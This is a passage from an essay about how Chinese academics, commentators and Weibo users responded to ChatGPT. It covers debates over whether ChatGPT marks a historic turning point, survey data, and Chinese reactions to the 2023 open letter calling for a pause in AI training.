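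Yang's condition was also too strict, as one of the article's own examples shows. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of 98.5% of human proteins, while decades of laboratory work had determined only 17%. Yang wrote that AlphaFold had made much of the work in that field pointless. AlphaFold did not choose its problem either, so AI can take over skilled work without meeting Yang's condition.

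Yang returned to the subject in late 2024 with *ChatGPT快两岁了,AI的下一步往何方?* ("ChatGPT Is Almost Two: Where Does AI Go Next?"), asking whether gains from scale had reached their limit and suggesting that large models might go through a quiet period like the one after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That quiet period did not come, as DeepSeek released R1 within months and the mathematical results followed in 2026. Yang had allowed for this, though, by quoting Bill Gates's remark that people overestimate the change in the next two years and underestimate the change in the next ten.

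One of Yang's arguments from 2023 still holds because it is about competition. If every company can give the same program the same instructions, they all become more efficient, but none gains an advantage over the others.

### What kind of turning point it was

Wen Yi, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, called ChatGPT a milestone in the third industrial revolution but denied that it had started a fourth (Antai College of Economics and Management, *Wen Yi*, July 2023). He defines these revolutions by changes in how industry produces things. In the first, machines replaced human labor in making consumer goods such as textiles. In the second, machines made the machines and materials that industry needed. The third uses information technology to replace mental work, as ChatGPT does.

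This dispute is about classification, and no advance in AI's intellectual abilities could settle it. A system that proves famous theorems still replaces mental work, so by Wen's definition it belongs to the third revolution. Even the mass loss of work that Feng predicted in 2026 would belong there. The label is therefore a poor measure of how much ChatGPT mattered. Wen's scheme is also open to challenge, because if machines making machines was enough to begin a second revolution, AI systems building better AI systems could reasonably count as the start of a fourth.

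Du Xiaomeng of Peking University said in August that ChatGPT marked a historic threshold between an information era and a knowledge era, in which knowledge becomes much easier to acquire (BiMBA's *Du Xiaomeng* (2023)). Chen (2023) suggested in *超越 ChatGPT* that generative AI might be the turning point between AI built for single purposes and general AI. Chen's claim was easier to test than Du's or Wen's, and it has held up, because the same models now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems.

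Wang Xingfu (2023), a colleague of Xu's in Fudan's School of Philosophy, made the most sweeping claim. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, Wang argued that earlier technology had extended human reach to other continents, perhaps to Mars, and down to cells and atoms. It had changed the conditions of human life, but people still did the thinking. Human civilization had rested on natural language and the human brain, which has limited memory and stamina. Now that machines could use natural language, they could converse with people and eventually with each other. Wang thought this could begin a "post-human" civilization.

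Wang and Xu both drew on Heidegger but reached opposite conclusions. Xu used Heidegger's account of idle talk to describe ChatGPT as an echo of the crowd. Wang used the philosopher's idea that language itself speaks through a thinker, and saw something similar in how large models produce ideas nobody planned. He even said that GPT had a human-like consciousness, judging by its behavior. That does not follow, because fluent behavior might not involve any experience. His main argument doesn't depend on this claim, though. He added that once a machine can do what people cannot, it no longer matters much whether it is conscious.

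The mathematical results of 2026 support Wang's claim that machines could go beyond the limits of human thinking. His claim about a new civilization is too vague to confirm or refute. He also feared that nobody could explain how the models worked or guarantee control over them, and he asked whether GPT was the start of a new human civilization or the end of civilization.

 

Wang Jinlin, another Fudan philosopher, called the argument a "war of the gods". He put Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of AI, and Henry Kissinger, who saw an intellectual revolution, on one side. He put the linguist Noam Chomsky and Yann LeCun, Meta's leading AI scientist, on the other. All four worked in the United States, so the Chinese debate partly continued an American one.

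### What people wrote on Weibo

*Last Week with ChatGPT*, a study of Weibo by Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), gives some idea of opinion outside the universities. The researchers collected 145,219 posts by 49,358 users from 30 November 2022 to 4 May 2023. Each post carried the ChatGPT hashtag and a keyword such as "AI", "education", "homework" or "law". A language model labeled the posts positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers compared those from before and after GPT-4's release.

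Most posts about ChatGPT in education were neutral. Before GPT-4, 15% were negative and 2.3% positive. Afterward, 12.2% were negative and 4.4% positive. Cheating in exams caused the most concern, but the share of negative posts about it fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. The share of positive posts about help with homework rose from 4.7% to 17.9%. Opinion on law and ethics barely moved, with just over 1% of posts positive in both periods.

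Tian and colleagues credited much of the improvement to GPT-4. But only 5,780 users posted in both periods, so the change may partly reflect different people joining the discussion. By the second period, users also had more time to get used to the chatbot.

The study also found about 16 times as many posts per month about ChatGPT as about Ernie Bot. That ratio is misleading because it compares ChatGPT's first five months, when it was new, with 14 months of Ernie Bot, from March 2023 to May 2024. But ChatGPT still drew more posts. The researchers found 54,743 about it in the seven weeks after GPT-4's release, about twice the 25,462 they found about Ernie Bot in all 14 months.

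These figures show that ChatGPT attracted far more attention than its best-known Chinese rival, even though OpenAI did not offer it in China. They don't show that users considered it the most important event of the era. The posts that the study quotes are anonymous, so they can't show whether the study collected Feng's essay.

### The call for a pause

The danger of AI became a major public topic in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 29 March, Founder Park published an article whose title said the letter raised a good question but was more like performance art. The article said AI safety deserved attention but dismissed a six-month halt as naive and impractical.

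Founder Park gave much of its attention to the letter's signatures. A screenshot of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's signature had spread on Twitter, but his name was no longer on the list. LeCun denied a report that he had signed and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Founder Park's staff submitted an invented name and could not tell how anyone would check it. They also noted that some signers would benefit from a pause, including Musk, who was planning his own AI laboratory. These were fair reasons to distrust the list, but they were irrelevant to whether more powerful systems would be dangerous. Founder Park also correctly predicted that the laboratories would not stop.

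Some Chinese experts did sign the call for a pause. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted one signer, Cai, who thought people had only a couple of years before AI grew beyond their imagination. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, was more concerned with giving schools time to rethink homework and exams. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*, an opinion article in the state-run China Daily on 3 April 2023, supported a pause, although according to its photo caption, leading Chinese technology companies did not want one.

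Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, took both sides of the question within five weeks. On 23 February he said ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened humanity within two to three years (Shi (2023), in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*). On 30 March he rejected the proposed pause and said failing to develop models like ChatGPT would be the biggest risk (Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*). He could have believed both, but he also had a commercial interest in opposing a pause, because 360 was about to open its own model to business testers. His three-year deadline passed in February 2026 without the prediction coming true.

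The best evidence of wider opinion is *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), an online survey of 566 people by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. The survey, which ended on 4 April, found that 27.4% supported the pause proposed in the open letter and another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models. Another 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% thought it would not work. Far more, 90.8%, wanted a mandatory safety and ethics framework for every large model used in public-facing services, as did 81.4% of respondents who worked on large models.

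The respondents were not typical of China, since 85% had already used a product based on a large model. They were also optimistic, with 86% expecting such models to be good for society. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* cited an estimate that 51% of American adults would support a pause. However, the American question mentioned that some technology leaders had signed the letter, and it went to a broader population, so the gap between the countries is uncertain.

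Zeng Yi, the AI researcher who led the Chinese survey, had signed the letter. He later told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. In February 2026 a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about the case for developing superintelligence slowly. China Daily published the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026).
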